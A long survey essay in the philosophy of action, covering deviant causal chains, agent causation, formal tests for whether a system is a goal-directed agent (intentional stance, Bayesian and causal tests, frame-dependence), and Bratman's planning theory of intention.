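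The climber matters for any account of agents as coherent, because his movement perfectly fits the beliefs and desires that cause it, yet it is not an action. Action therefore requires more than attitudes that cause behaviour and fit it well.

In other cases the person does act, but the result comes about by luck. Davidson imagined a gunman who misses his victim by a mile but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Roderick Chisholm imagined a nephew who sets out to kill his uncle and, on the way, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. The gunman fired intentionally and the nephew drove intentionally, but neither killed his victim intentionally. The usual solution is to require that the result come about roughly as the agent planned. This handles both cases, since neither man planned for the death to happen the way it did. The word "roughly"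 is needed because few plans work out exactly.

The climber's case is harder because what he did neither followed a plan nor departed from one. Mele proposed that an action must have an intention as its proximate cause, which excludes the climber because nervousness came between his attitudes and the movement of his hand. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between any intention and the movement of a hand. The proposal therefore needs an account of why those intermediate causes are compatible with action and nervousness is not.

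Another group of repairs, from Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith, requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who meant to let go would open his hand differently if the rope were sticky, and would change what he was doing if he noticed that a safety latch still fastened the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's hand would make no such adjustments. Harry Frankfurt similarly argued that a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it is going on, whatever came before. Kieran Setiya combines guidance with the causal theory by requiring that the desire continue to guide the behaviour it started.

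These repairs handle Davidson's climber well, but they work less well when the causal chain includes a second person. Suppose a climber has lost the use of his hand, and a neurologist reads his intentions from a scanner and chooses to stimulate his muscles to match, adjusting for how sticky the rope is. The movement is as sensitive to the climber's intentions as the repairs could require, but it is unclear whether the climber let go or the neurologist did it for him. If an automatic prosthesis did the same job, most people would say that the climber let go. The difference is hard to explain without saying who was in control, and control is part of what the theory was supposed to explain.

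The philosopher Brewer offers a different diagnosis, that the climber lets go because she has that belief and desire, but not because they are reasons to let go. A thought that had nothing to do with the rope might also have loosened her grip if it had horrified her as much. This seems right about the climber, but using it to repair the theory requires explaining how a state's being a reason can affect what it causes, which is close to the question Davidson started with.

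Davidson doubted that anyone would spell out the right way of causing an action. Goldman thought this was a job for science, and some recent philosophers have taken a similar approach, explaining deviance as a failure of attention or of fine motor control. There is still no agreed solution. Speaks asks whether leaving the problem to science makes Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. It probably isn't quite as unexplained, since even an incomplete causal theory can distinguish the haircut from the soda. Some philosophers also argue that the rival theories face deviant cases too.

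### Whether the theory leaves the agent out

Some critics think the climber example reflects a more serious problem with the standard theory. On that theory, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes a movement, and the agent seems to be merely the place where this happens.

J. David Velleman illustrates his version of the complaint with a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The man's replies grow sharper, and they part in anger. He later realises that his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship before they met, and that this resolution had sharpened his remarks. His attitudes caused his words, but he may feel that the words came from his resentment rather than from him. Frankfurt had suggested that people take part in their actions by wanting certain desires to move them. Velleman objected that a person can disown these higher-order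 desires too. He looked for an attitude that nobody can disown and settled on the desire to act in accordance with reasons, because anyone who steps back to ask whether to act on that desire is already looking for a reason, and so is acting on it.

Mele has a substantive reason for replying that the man takes part in the quarrel, but defectively. A desire can't be the agent, or stand in for the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. On Mele's view, the agent in human action is the human being. At most, the man's agency in the quarrel is diminished rather than absent, and the standard theory was meant only to explain what intentional action is, not what it is at its best. Mele's description seems the better one, because the man owes his friend a kind of apology that he would not owe for words shouted in a fever.

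Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, makes a more radical objection, which adding further mental states would not meet. She argues that people do many things intentionally even though no event is their doing of them. One person decides not to take a chocolate and leaves her arm where it is, and another lets the telephone ring. A theory that identifies actions with bodily movements cannot account for these cases, though the people's beliefs and desires explain what they did as usual. Hornsby also imagines a woman who spoils a show to take revenge on the producer. She may have drugged the leading performer's drink or simply failed to turn up. In either case she spoiled the show because she wanted revenge, and the explanation is the same although only the drugging involved a movement. Hornsby argues that such explanations tell us why the agent did what she did, not why a movement occurred.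 *Agency and Alienation* therefore rejects Velleman's search for an agent among the workings of the mind and says we should look instead at the agent's place in the world she inhabits.

Randolph Clarke replies to the point about omissions that a person who intentionally refrains from something usually has an intention not to do it, and that this intention plays much the same causal role as intentions do in action. He adds that a theory of action need not cover everything that people intentionally leave undone. Hornsby's claim about explanation is harder to assess. "The car stopped because it ran out of petrol" is a statement about the car, but events in the engine make it true. A causal theorist can treat "she did it because she wanted revenge" in the same way. Hornsby would deny that the two cases are alike, and much of the dispute is about whether facts about what agents do need underlying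 events of this kind to make them true.

### Agents as causes

Other philosophers restore the agent's role by treating the agent as a cause. Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, argued for this view from moral responsibility. If a man is responsible for shooting someone, he argued, then it was in his power not to shoot. If the man's own beliefs and desires caused the shot, it was not in his power, any more than a weak dam can hold back a flood. Chisholm allowed that the man might be responsible for having those beliefs and desires, but then the same question arises about them. If nothing caused the shot, nobody was responsible for it. The remaining possibility is that the man himself caused some event that no other event caused.

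Chisholm illustrated this with a line from Aristotle, in which a man's hand moves a staff and the staff moves a stone. Events in the man's brain and muscles caused his hand to move, the hand's motion caused the staff's, and the staff's motion caused the stone's. Chisholm called this kind of causation, in which one event causes another, transeunt causation. But he held that the man himself caused at least one event, probably in his brain, and he called this immanent causation. The man need not know about that event, just as he need not know that he is stirring the air as he moves the staff. Chisholm therefore described each of us, when we act, as a "prime mover unmoved".

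Chisholm himself asked how the man's causing the brain event differs from the event's just happening. No further event marks the difference, since nothing the man did brought the brain event about. Chisholm answered that the difference is simply that in one case the man caused it. He thought causation between events was no clearer, because it is just as hard to say what "B caused A" adds to "B happened and then A happened".

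The comparison helps him less than he thought. C. D. Broad had objected that a persisting thing cannot explain why its effect occurs when it does. The gunman existed for years before the shot, so his existence doesn't explain its timing, but an event such as seeing his enemy could. Critics add that calling the agent a cause doesn't explain what the agent's control consists in. The argument also depends on the premise that a person whose own desires cause an act could not have done otherwise in the sense that responsibility requires, which many philosophers deny.

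There are other ways to defend the idea that an agent's power to act involves more than mental events. Some philosophers hold that an agent can begin an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention. On another view, every bodily action begins with an uncaused act of will. This is hard to accept because events in the brain do not seem to occur without causes. In *Agents and their Actions*, Alvarez and Hyman make agent causation seem less mysterious by starting from the idea that an agent is anything that makes things happen, including beavers that build dams and oxygen that rusts iron. On their view, the agent does not cause the action itself. But this sense of "agent" covers both the woman at the light switch and the fire that burns a log, so something else is needed to distinguish them.

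### Whether animals and programs act for reasons

If agents must have beliefs, desires and intentions, many animals may fail to qualify. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have such attitudes. Others credit an animal with these attitudes whenever they best explain its behaviour, but it can be hard to judge whether they do. Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, which need not represent anything, sometimes explains behaviour as well as a desire does. On this theory, an agent must also be able to combine its beliefs and desires, treating a goal and a fact about how to reach it as premises.

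Yet some creatures clearly act while showing little sign of reasoning. Frankfurt's example was a spider walking along the ground. The spider moves its own legs, which is different from having them pulled by strings. Barandiaran and colleagues count even bacteria as minimal agents. People, too, often act without seeming to consult a belief or a desire, as when a practised driver changes gear or a jazz player answers a phrase before there is time to think. Defenders of the standard theory reply that it never required conscious thought. The driver's intention to get home can set off the routines of driving without a separate intention for each, and that intention explains why the driver is in the car.

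That reply works for people, whose habits can serve longer-term intentions, but not for a bacterium. The usual answer there is to stop claiming that the theory covers all agency, and to limit it to intentional agency and the unintentional actions that depend on it. On this view, simpler creatures have a more basic kind of agency, and people who govern themselves well have a more refined one. Philosophers now often divide the subject this way. Ferrero, in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* (2022), gives minimal, animal, intentional and rational agency a chapter each. The division removes the conflict with the spider, but the theory then explains what some agents can do rather than what agents are, and it leaves open what all the kinds have in common.

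Whether a program can act intentionally depends on what it takes to have a belief. If a thing has beliefs and desires whenever describing it that way predicts its behaviour, as Daniel Dennett held, nothing obvious prevents a program from acting intentionally. Most defenders of the causal theory also require the right internal states, with the right content. In the courier's program, a stored goal and a timetable entry might together produce a booking, and a change to the entry might produce a different one. The goal and the entry would then play part of the causal role of a desire and a belief, though a realist could still deny that they mean anything to the program. If the realist is right, the program lacks intentional agency even though it books the ferry. It would also lack minimal agency, because Barandiaran and colleagues require a system that maintains itself.

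## Tests of whether a system is an agent

If having beliefs means that others can predict your behavior by treating you as a believer, an observer can test for beliefs from outside. Dennett stated this idea informally, and computer scientists have since expressed it mathematically. Others have proposed experiments to detect something that prediction alone can miss.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

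Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From what he calls the physical stance, the player works out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing currents through the circuits. This would work in principle, but nobody could do it during a game. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

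From the design stance, the player assumes that the machine works as designed and follows its program. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we can predict what it will do only by using physics.

A player who takes the intentional stance towards a chess computer treats it as a rational agent. The player works out what the computer ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The player then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires in the light of those beliefs, which in chess means making the best move. The prediction can be useful without being exact, since a typical position allows many legal moves but only about half a dozen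 worth considering. The strategy also works on animals. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, someone who has never studied mice can predict that it will go towards the cheese.

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a computer helps to predict its behaviour. He left open whether it really has them. By 1981 he held that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to being a believer. On this view, a system is an agent with beliefs and desires if one can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as one.

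### The stone, the thermostat and the go player

If a system counted as an agent whenever we could predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, everything would seem to qualify. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture hall. One could describe it as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. He replies that this description doesn't help us predict anything new, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

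In the similar case of a falling stone, Newton's laws predict the path directly. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola, as Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices*.

The thermostat is harder to classify. Orseau and colleagues note that a rule ("if the room is colder than the setting, heat it") and a goal ("keep the room near the setting") are about equally simple descriptions of it. Dennett allows it perhaps half a dozen beliefs, but thin ones, because nothing in the mechanism is specifically about heat. With other sensors and switches attached, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If an engineer added an eye that can spot shivering people, some facts about geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, each addition would rule out other jobs the device could do,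 until only one interpretation of its internal states was practical. Dennett therefore sees the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter condition, that attributing desires to a system must unify behavior that no single mechanism unifies. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different inputs, and probably no single mechanism covers all these cases and nothing else the animal does. Saying that it wants food captures what they have in common. A simple thermostat has one mechanism that covers everything it does, so attributing desires to it doesn't unify its behavior any further.

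The game-playing computer is the clearest case of the three. The go program AlphaGo contains a neural network that proposes moves. Orseau and colleagues observe that this network plays well even without searching ahead, when it only reacts to the board. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" takes a few words. The intentional stance can therefore suit a system that does no planning.

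Robert Nozick objected that the usefulness of describing people in terms of beliefs and desires might only reflect human ignorance. Suppose that Martians could predict every particle on Wall Street by physics alone. They might have no more need to attribute beliefs to people than engineers have to attribute them to thermostats. Dennett answers that such Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares by telephone, countless different finger movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires captures the pattern they share. He says that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. This is a convincing argument that the pattern exists, but it doesn't show that having beliefs is nothing more than fitting the pattern, and a realist about mental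 states will still deny that.

### A Bayesian test

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system that receives inputs and produces outputs, and considers two kinds of hypothesis. If the system is a device, some rule leads from its inputs and past outputs to its next output. If it is an agent, it usually takes an action that is best for some goal. The observer begins by giving each kind a probability of one half. After the observer has seen a trajectory, Bayes' rule gives

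P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the average probability of the observed actions under the agent hypotheses, and M_d is their average probability under the device hypotheses.

The experiments use a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle can move up, down, left or right. A device's move depends on what is in the square ahead and which move it made last. An agent's goal is to reach one particular balloon. Agents sometimes make mistakes, so the calculation averages over all possible error rates.

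For a device, take one context that comes up n times, and let n₁ to n₄ be the number of times the system made each of the four moves there. That context contributes

3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!

and M_d is the product over all contexts. For an agent with a given goal, suppose that exactly one move is best at each of T steps and that the system takes it on k of them. The probability of its actions is then

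(1/3)^(T − k) / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. M_g is the average over the four goals.

Suppose the triangle is already moving right along an empty row, with the magenta balloon twelve squares ahead, and it moves right ten more times. Each step is the single best move for reaching magenta, so the actions have a probability of 1/11 under that goal. The goal has a weight of 1/4, and the other goals can only add to M_g, so M_g is at least 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. For the device, all ten steps fall in one context, with an empty square ahead and a last move to the right, and the triangle makes the same move each time. M_d is therefore 3! × 10!/13! = 6/1716, or 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is at least (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), which is about 0.87.

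The device hypotheses do worse because they leave more to be estimated from the moves. They give the first move to the right a probability of 1/4, the next 2/5, then 3/6, and so on up to 10/13. Once the goal is known, the agent hypotheses give the same moves probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, and so on up to 10/11. A turn widens the gap. If the triangle goes up five squares, meets a wall, and then goes right five times along the only route to the balloon, the device's move probabilities must be estimated in three contexts instead of one. By the same formulas, the probability of "agent" rises to at least 0.994. But if all four balloons lie behind the triangle as it moves right, each of the original ten steps is wrong for every goal, and the probability of "agent" falls to about 0.0004, although the movement is the same.

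Orseau and colleagues tried six kinds of trajectory. The scores below are the negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| Trajectory | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns when it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
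| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (0.92) |

Most of these verdicts agree with common sense, including the one on the system that reaches the blue balloon by a poor route. The random walker is classed as a device only because the device hypotheses predict it slightly less badly. The system that changes its mind counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of goal in that trial. Without that allowance, its agent score would have been 92.14 and it would have been classed as a device. Orseau and colleagues say that a simple rule about turning describes the wall-following system better than a desire to avoid walls does. They may be right, but the experiment did not compare the two descriptions,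 because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals.

The choice of device hypotheses matters as much as the choice of goals. The triangle in the ten-step example could have been a puck sliding across ice, which would also score at least 0.87, and about 0.97 after 25 squares. The puck scores this high because the device hypotheses in the experiment give no special weight to simple rules such as "keep going". An observer who expected such rules would reach a different answer.

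In the most general version of the test, every computable rule is a possible device, and shorter programs get more weight. The difficulty is that one of these programs takes a goal and computes the best actions for it. Any agent can therefore be treated as a device by adding a fixed amount of program length, however long the agent is observed. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising slow programs. But this penalty would apply to devices' computing time and not to agents' planning, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose giving goals less weight. The probability that a system is an agent depends partly on such adjustments, so they call it subjective. They did not check it against people's judgements.

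*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) addresses some of these limits by measuring degrees of goal-directedness instead of classifying a system as an agent or a device. It measures how much a given utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, helps to predict the system's behaviour, however competent the system is. An incompetent agent can therefore still count as pursuing a goal. If a system succeeds but has a low score, its success could easily be an accident.

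Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, object that Orseau and colleagues tested only small gridworlds. They compare how likely a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is to be drawn at random with how likely it is to result from drawing a reward at random and then finding a nearly optimal policy for it. In artificial environments with ten states and four actions, the policies that scored as more goal-directed tended to reach more states and stay put less often. Such movement is a reasonable sign of goal-directedness in general, but its absence would count against an agent whose goal was to stay where it is.

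### Goals that fit any behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study what they call "as-if" agency. They ask when one can consistently describe a system as if it had beliefs and a goal, and leave open whether it is truly an agent. To do this, a theorist specifies an environment that the system "believes" it is in and an event that counts as success. The description is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

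Every system provably has some permissible description. If a system is deterministic, meaning that its history determines its next output, there is a description under which its actual behaviour is the only optimal one. In this description, the system believes that any other behaviour would make success impossible. Similarly, for any behaviour, one can construct a utility function that the behaviour maximises.

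McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge to the Bayesian test, since optimal behaviour cannot distinguish agents from other systems if everything is optimal for something. The test can meet this challenge by giving less weight to complicated goals. A description that lists every move the system must make is as long as the behaviour itself, so it will hardly ever score best. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such descriptions would be useful, and acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which descriptions are better. The theorem does rule out a test that requires only that some goal fit the behaviour. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), treats the intentional stance as optional and says that most systems will probably allow many descriptions.

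The beliefs in such descriptions are also hard to separate from the goals. Suppose that a system needs to succeed only once. There is a 90 per cent chance that its first move succeeded and put it in situation X, and a 10 per cent chance that it failed and put it in situation Y. The system can't tell which situation it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, but only action B would work in Y. The best choice is B, because a second success gains the system nothing. If it chooses B, one observer could say that it is certain it is in Y. Another could say that it thinks X is nine times as likely as Y but sees no value in succeeding twice. Both descriptions fit, so the system's behaviour alone doesn't settle what it believes.

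### A causal test

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, if the 10:15 ferry starts sailing to another island, a courier who learns of the change will look for a different boat, while a cart that runs aboard on rails every morning will keep doing so.

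Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything could, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. They argue that the Bayesian test could mistake such accidental success for agency because it considers only what the system actually does. They add that the test works poorly on very simple choices. A single yes-or-no decision already has such a short description that mentioning a goal cannot shorten it. The sliding puck supports their objection about accidents, because it would slide on as before if someone moved the balloon to another row.

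They show how to look for agents by experiment with a mouse on three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

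pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. Going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and going left with probability 0.70. A mouse that knows about the change will go left. It should also change direction if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that p falls to 0.25, because aiming away from the cheese is then the best way to slide into it. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would have matched the real one for as long as q was 0.9, and would have gone on going right after either change.

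The experimenter must keep the change in place over many trials so that the mouse can find out about it. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into a habit, would show nothing. Kenton and colleagues also use such experiments to find out what an agent wants. If the experimenter makes the cheese's arrival independent of the mouse's position, the mouse will stop adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

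They prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. For example, agents must choose optimally, and the experimenter must be able to change every relevant mechanism in a way that the agents can learn about. The procedure also fails in some ordinary situations. If a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, it treats them as one agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on this causal one but adds the internal condition that the system must be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes.

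A thermostat on its own fails the causal test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same of most policies that a program learns by trial and error and its developers then freeze. The frozen policy doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

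One can take the idea too far. If a plumber picked out the rock to fit the pipe, then the rock together with the plumber's choice passes the test too, which seems right about the plumber but uninformative about the rock. A frozen program that can read is harder to classify than one that plays a fixed game. If someone told the courier's program in plain words that the 10:15 now sails elsewhere, it might book another boat without any change to its stored numbers. One could call this a change of policy, or the same policy responding to new input.

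### Whether agency depends on a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that such choices are unavoidable. It divides the conditions for agency proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues into four, and argues that applying each one requires a prior commitment. It calls the four commitments together a reference frame.

A frame needs a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick that may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing with it. For a program that learns with a neural network, the agent could include all the layers of the network or only the last few, and this choice may change quantities such as the agent's best policy.

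Deciding whether a system is the source of its actions requires a set of causal variables. Here Abel and colleagues rely on a limitation that Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their own procedure. If a causal diagram leaves out a real decision but includes its direct effects, the procedure will label those effects as decisions. Similarly, the last steps towards what the agent ultimately wants will look like the goal if the diagram omits the real one.

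Attributing goals to a system requires a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones. Without one, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could be said to have the goal "set the temperature to 20", and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A test of agency must also specify which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A policy that maps each input to an action adapts in the sense that its output varies with its input, but not in the sense of changing how it responds to the same input. Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and give neither a formal proof nor a mathematical definition of a frame.

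Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly favors an account in which the system determines its own goals, because descriptions from the intentional stance may vary with how much agency the observer assumes.

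The argument from frames is stronger for some conditions than for others. A person and a person with a stick are different systems, and each could have a definite degree of agency. Abel and colleagues expect this reply and say that their case doesn't depend on boundaries alone. Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the point about boundaries, because on their account a living cell defines its own boundary. The thermostat example mainly shows that "adaptation" has several meanings. Once someone has chosen a meaning, they can check whether the thermostat satisfies it, and the answer is a fact about the thermostat. Similarly, people have to choose how high a mountain must be, but they can then measure whether a hill is that high. The case of causal variables is the most troubling, because two people can apply the same method to the same system and find its decisions in different places.

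Even if agency is relative to a frame, it needn't be a matter of opinion. A passenger sitting on a ferry is at rest relative to the deck and moving relative to the quay, whatever anyone thinks. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes this kind of approach. It defines an agent relative to declared choices, such as what counts as outside the system and over what period to measure its influence, and compares systems only when these choices match. But physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has yet supplied such rules for agency. Without them, or some reason to prefer certain frames, Kagan and colleagues have a point, since a loose enough frame would make the rock an agent.

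The most promising reason to prefer a frame is that it predicts well. Abel and colleagues suggest this as a possible principle, and the idea goes back to Dennett. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each shows only how well a formal model fits a system. But how well a given model fits does not depend on the observer. A model of a mouse that wants cheese predicts what a real mouse will do when the cheese moves, but not what a clockwork mouse will do.

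Kagan and colleagues hope to avoid frames by looking at how a system processes information. Class I systems respond to their input without memory, Class II systems have an internal state but fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done. Only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to that class is not enough. This excludes thermostats, but the classification also depends on choices. It puts on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch the heating fully on or fully off, in Class II. One could separate them by whether the device remembers its last setting, but whether it does depends on which parts and variables one includes.

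If Abel and colleagues are right, the statement "this program is an agent" is incomplete until someone specifies which system it is about, which goals are in question and what would count as adapting. Specifying these would resolve some disputes. People who disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent may be drawing the system's boundary in different places, one around the box on the wall and the other around the box and its designers. The choice of boundary can depend on what someone needs to know. An engineer who wants to predict what a frozen policy will do tomorrow should draw the boundary around the policy, because it will not adapt. Someone who wants to know why the policy pursues its goals should include its training.

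## What intentions and plans add to beliefs and desires

Davidson's early theory explained intentional action using only desires and beliefs, without treating intention as a third state. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, calls this a "glue theory" because, on this view, intention is just whatever joins the action to the desire and the belief.

Intentions for the future are harder to treat this way, because there is no action yet. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, describes two attempts. Robert Audi says people intend to do something if they think they are likely to do it and want to do it more than anything else. Wayne Davis says they intend to do it if they believe their desire will lead them to do it. These definitions seem to leave something out. A man who has just been insulted may want more than anything to hit back, and may expect from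 experience that this desire will lead him to do it, while he is still deciding whether to. He fits both definitions but does not yet intend to hit anyone.

A few philosophers still defend a reduction of this kind. The best-known case against it is in Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*.

### Settling a question

Bratman (1987) argues that intentions have effects that even the strongest desires lack. If an intention lasts until the time for action and nothing interferes, it controls what the agent does, whereas a desire is one influence among several. An agent who intends to do something also normally treats the question of whether to do it as settled. The intention then prompts further reasoning about how to carry it out and what other options it rules out.

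Suppose that at half past eight the courier badly wants to deliver the parcel by noon but is still considering an evening delivery instead. At nine it decides on noon. It then stops considering whether to deliver by noon, starts working out how, and turns down a job that would keep it in town until eleven.

This is why intentions, unlike desires, can't conflict harmlessly. If the courier intended both to board the 10:15 ferry and to see a customer across town at 10:15, it would make arrangements for each, and some of them would be wasted. Bratman bases the demand for consistency on the use of intentions in coordination. A plan can coordinate an agent's activities only if all of it could succeed in the world as the agent believes it to be.

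These roles don't prove that intentions are irreducible. As Mintoff points out, someone who reduces intentions to desires and beliefs can accept that intentions play these roles and claim that the right combination of desires and beliefs plays them. Bratman calls his argument in *Two Faces of Intention* indirect because it shows how well a theory works if it treats intentions as distinct. But the reductionist still has to say which combination settles a question about what to do. Adding to a strong desire that the agent has stopped deliberating comes close to conceding that intentions are distinct.

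### Why limited agents make partial plans

An agent could in principle decide nothing in advance and deal with each choice as it arises. Bratman gives two reasons why people don't live like this. Deliberation takes time, and people often have too little of it when they must act, so deciding early lets careful thought guide later action. People also need to coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, adds that coordination requires people to predict their own conduct, which they could hardly do by studying the complicated mechanisms that produce it. An animal that uses what it perceives to pursue food may act with a purpose without ever planning in this sense.

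The same limits explain why plans are partial. At nine o'clock the courier doesn't know which roads on the island are open or who will answer the door, and preparing for every possibility would take longer than the crossing.

A partial plan guides further reasoning by raising problems to solve and ruling out some of the solutions. In Bratman's example, a traveller intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without considering its price. That leaves a taxi and a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. Similarly, once the courier intends to board the 10:15, it has to find a way to the harbour. Going past the depot to collect a second parcel would get it there at 10:30, so it rules out that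 route and can choose among the others on cost.

Roy (2008), in *Thinking before Acting*, contrasts Bratman's view with the older view that an intention is simply the result of practical reasoning. For Bratman, an intention is also a starting point for later reasoning.

If agents plan because of their limits, an agent without limits should have little use for planning. Van Hees and Roy (2007) find roughly this in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* for a single decision-maker who can work out every consequence without effort. In their example, the agent can take a payoff of 40 or toss a coin. Heads pays 100, and tails leads to a further choice between 0 and 100. Tossing the coin has an expected value of 100 if the agent would take the 100 after tails, and 50 if it would take the 0. An ideal agent sees this immediately and will choose correctly at each point, so saying that it also "intends"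 the best plan adds nothing to the model. A limited agent that faces thousands of such branches may do better to settle on the toss and think about tails only if it comes up.

### Choosing between equal options

Van Hees and Roy do find that even an ideal agent has one use for intentions, which is to break ties. In the story of Buridan's ass, the animal starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. If the courier has two equally good roads to the harbour, its beliefs and desires don't favour either. It can still form an intention to take the coast road, and then plan to buy fuel at the garage on that road.

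Cases like this are a problem for a theory Davidson adopted after he gave up the glue theory, that an intention is an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. If the judgement means that the action is better than any alternative, the courier can't intend to take either road. If it means only that the action is no worse than the alternatives, the courier could intend to take both roads while knowing that it can take only one.

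The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence by Eugene Chislenko, who suggests that an agent in this position can drift until one option stands out. The ass might find itself slightly nearer to one bale and eat that. Drifting won't help when the options are very different, neither is better, and they aren't equally good, as may happen with a career in law and a career in music. A slightly higher salary for the lawyer wouldn't settle the choice. People still make such choices, and the decision adds something that their evaluation of the options did not contain.

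### The two targets

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman argues against what he calls the Simple View, that people intend whatever they do intentionally. The view is natural, and *Contrastive Intentions* notes that it seems to follow from two truisms: we do intentionally what we choose to do, and choosing to do something involves forming an intention to do it. Bratman's argument uses an example that he builds up in stages.

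A player guides a missile towards a target in a video game. The game is hard and she doubts she will succeed, but she is skilled and hits the target in the way she was trying to. She is also ambidextrous, so she next plays two such games at once, one with each hand. She hits target 1 and misses target 2. Finally, she learns that the two machines are linked, so that if both missiles are about to hit, both machines shut down. Hitting either target earns a reward, so she still tries for both, and again she hits target 1.

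Bratman's argument about this last case runs as follows:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, she therefore intends to hit target 1.
3. Her attitude to target 2 is exactly the same, so she also intends to hit target 2.
4. She knows that she cannot hit both, so it would be irrational of her to have both intentions.
5. She is not being irrational.

So she does not have both intentions. Since she has the same attitude to each target, she has neither, and the Simple View is false.

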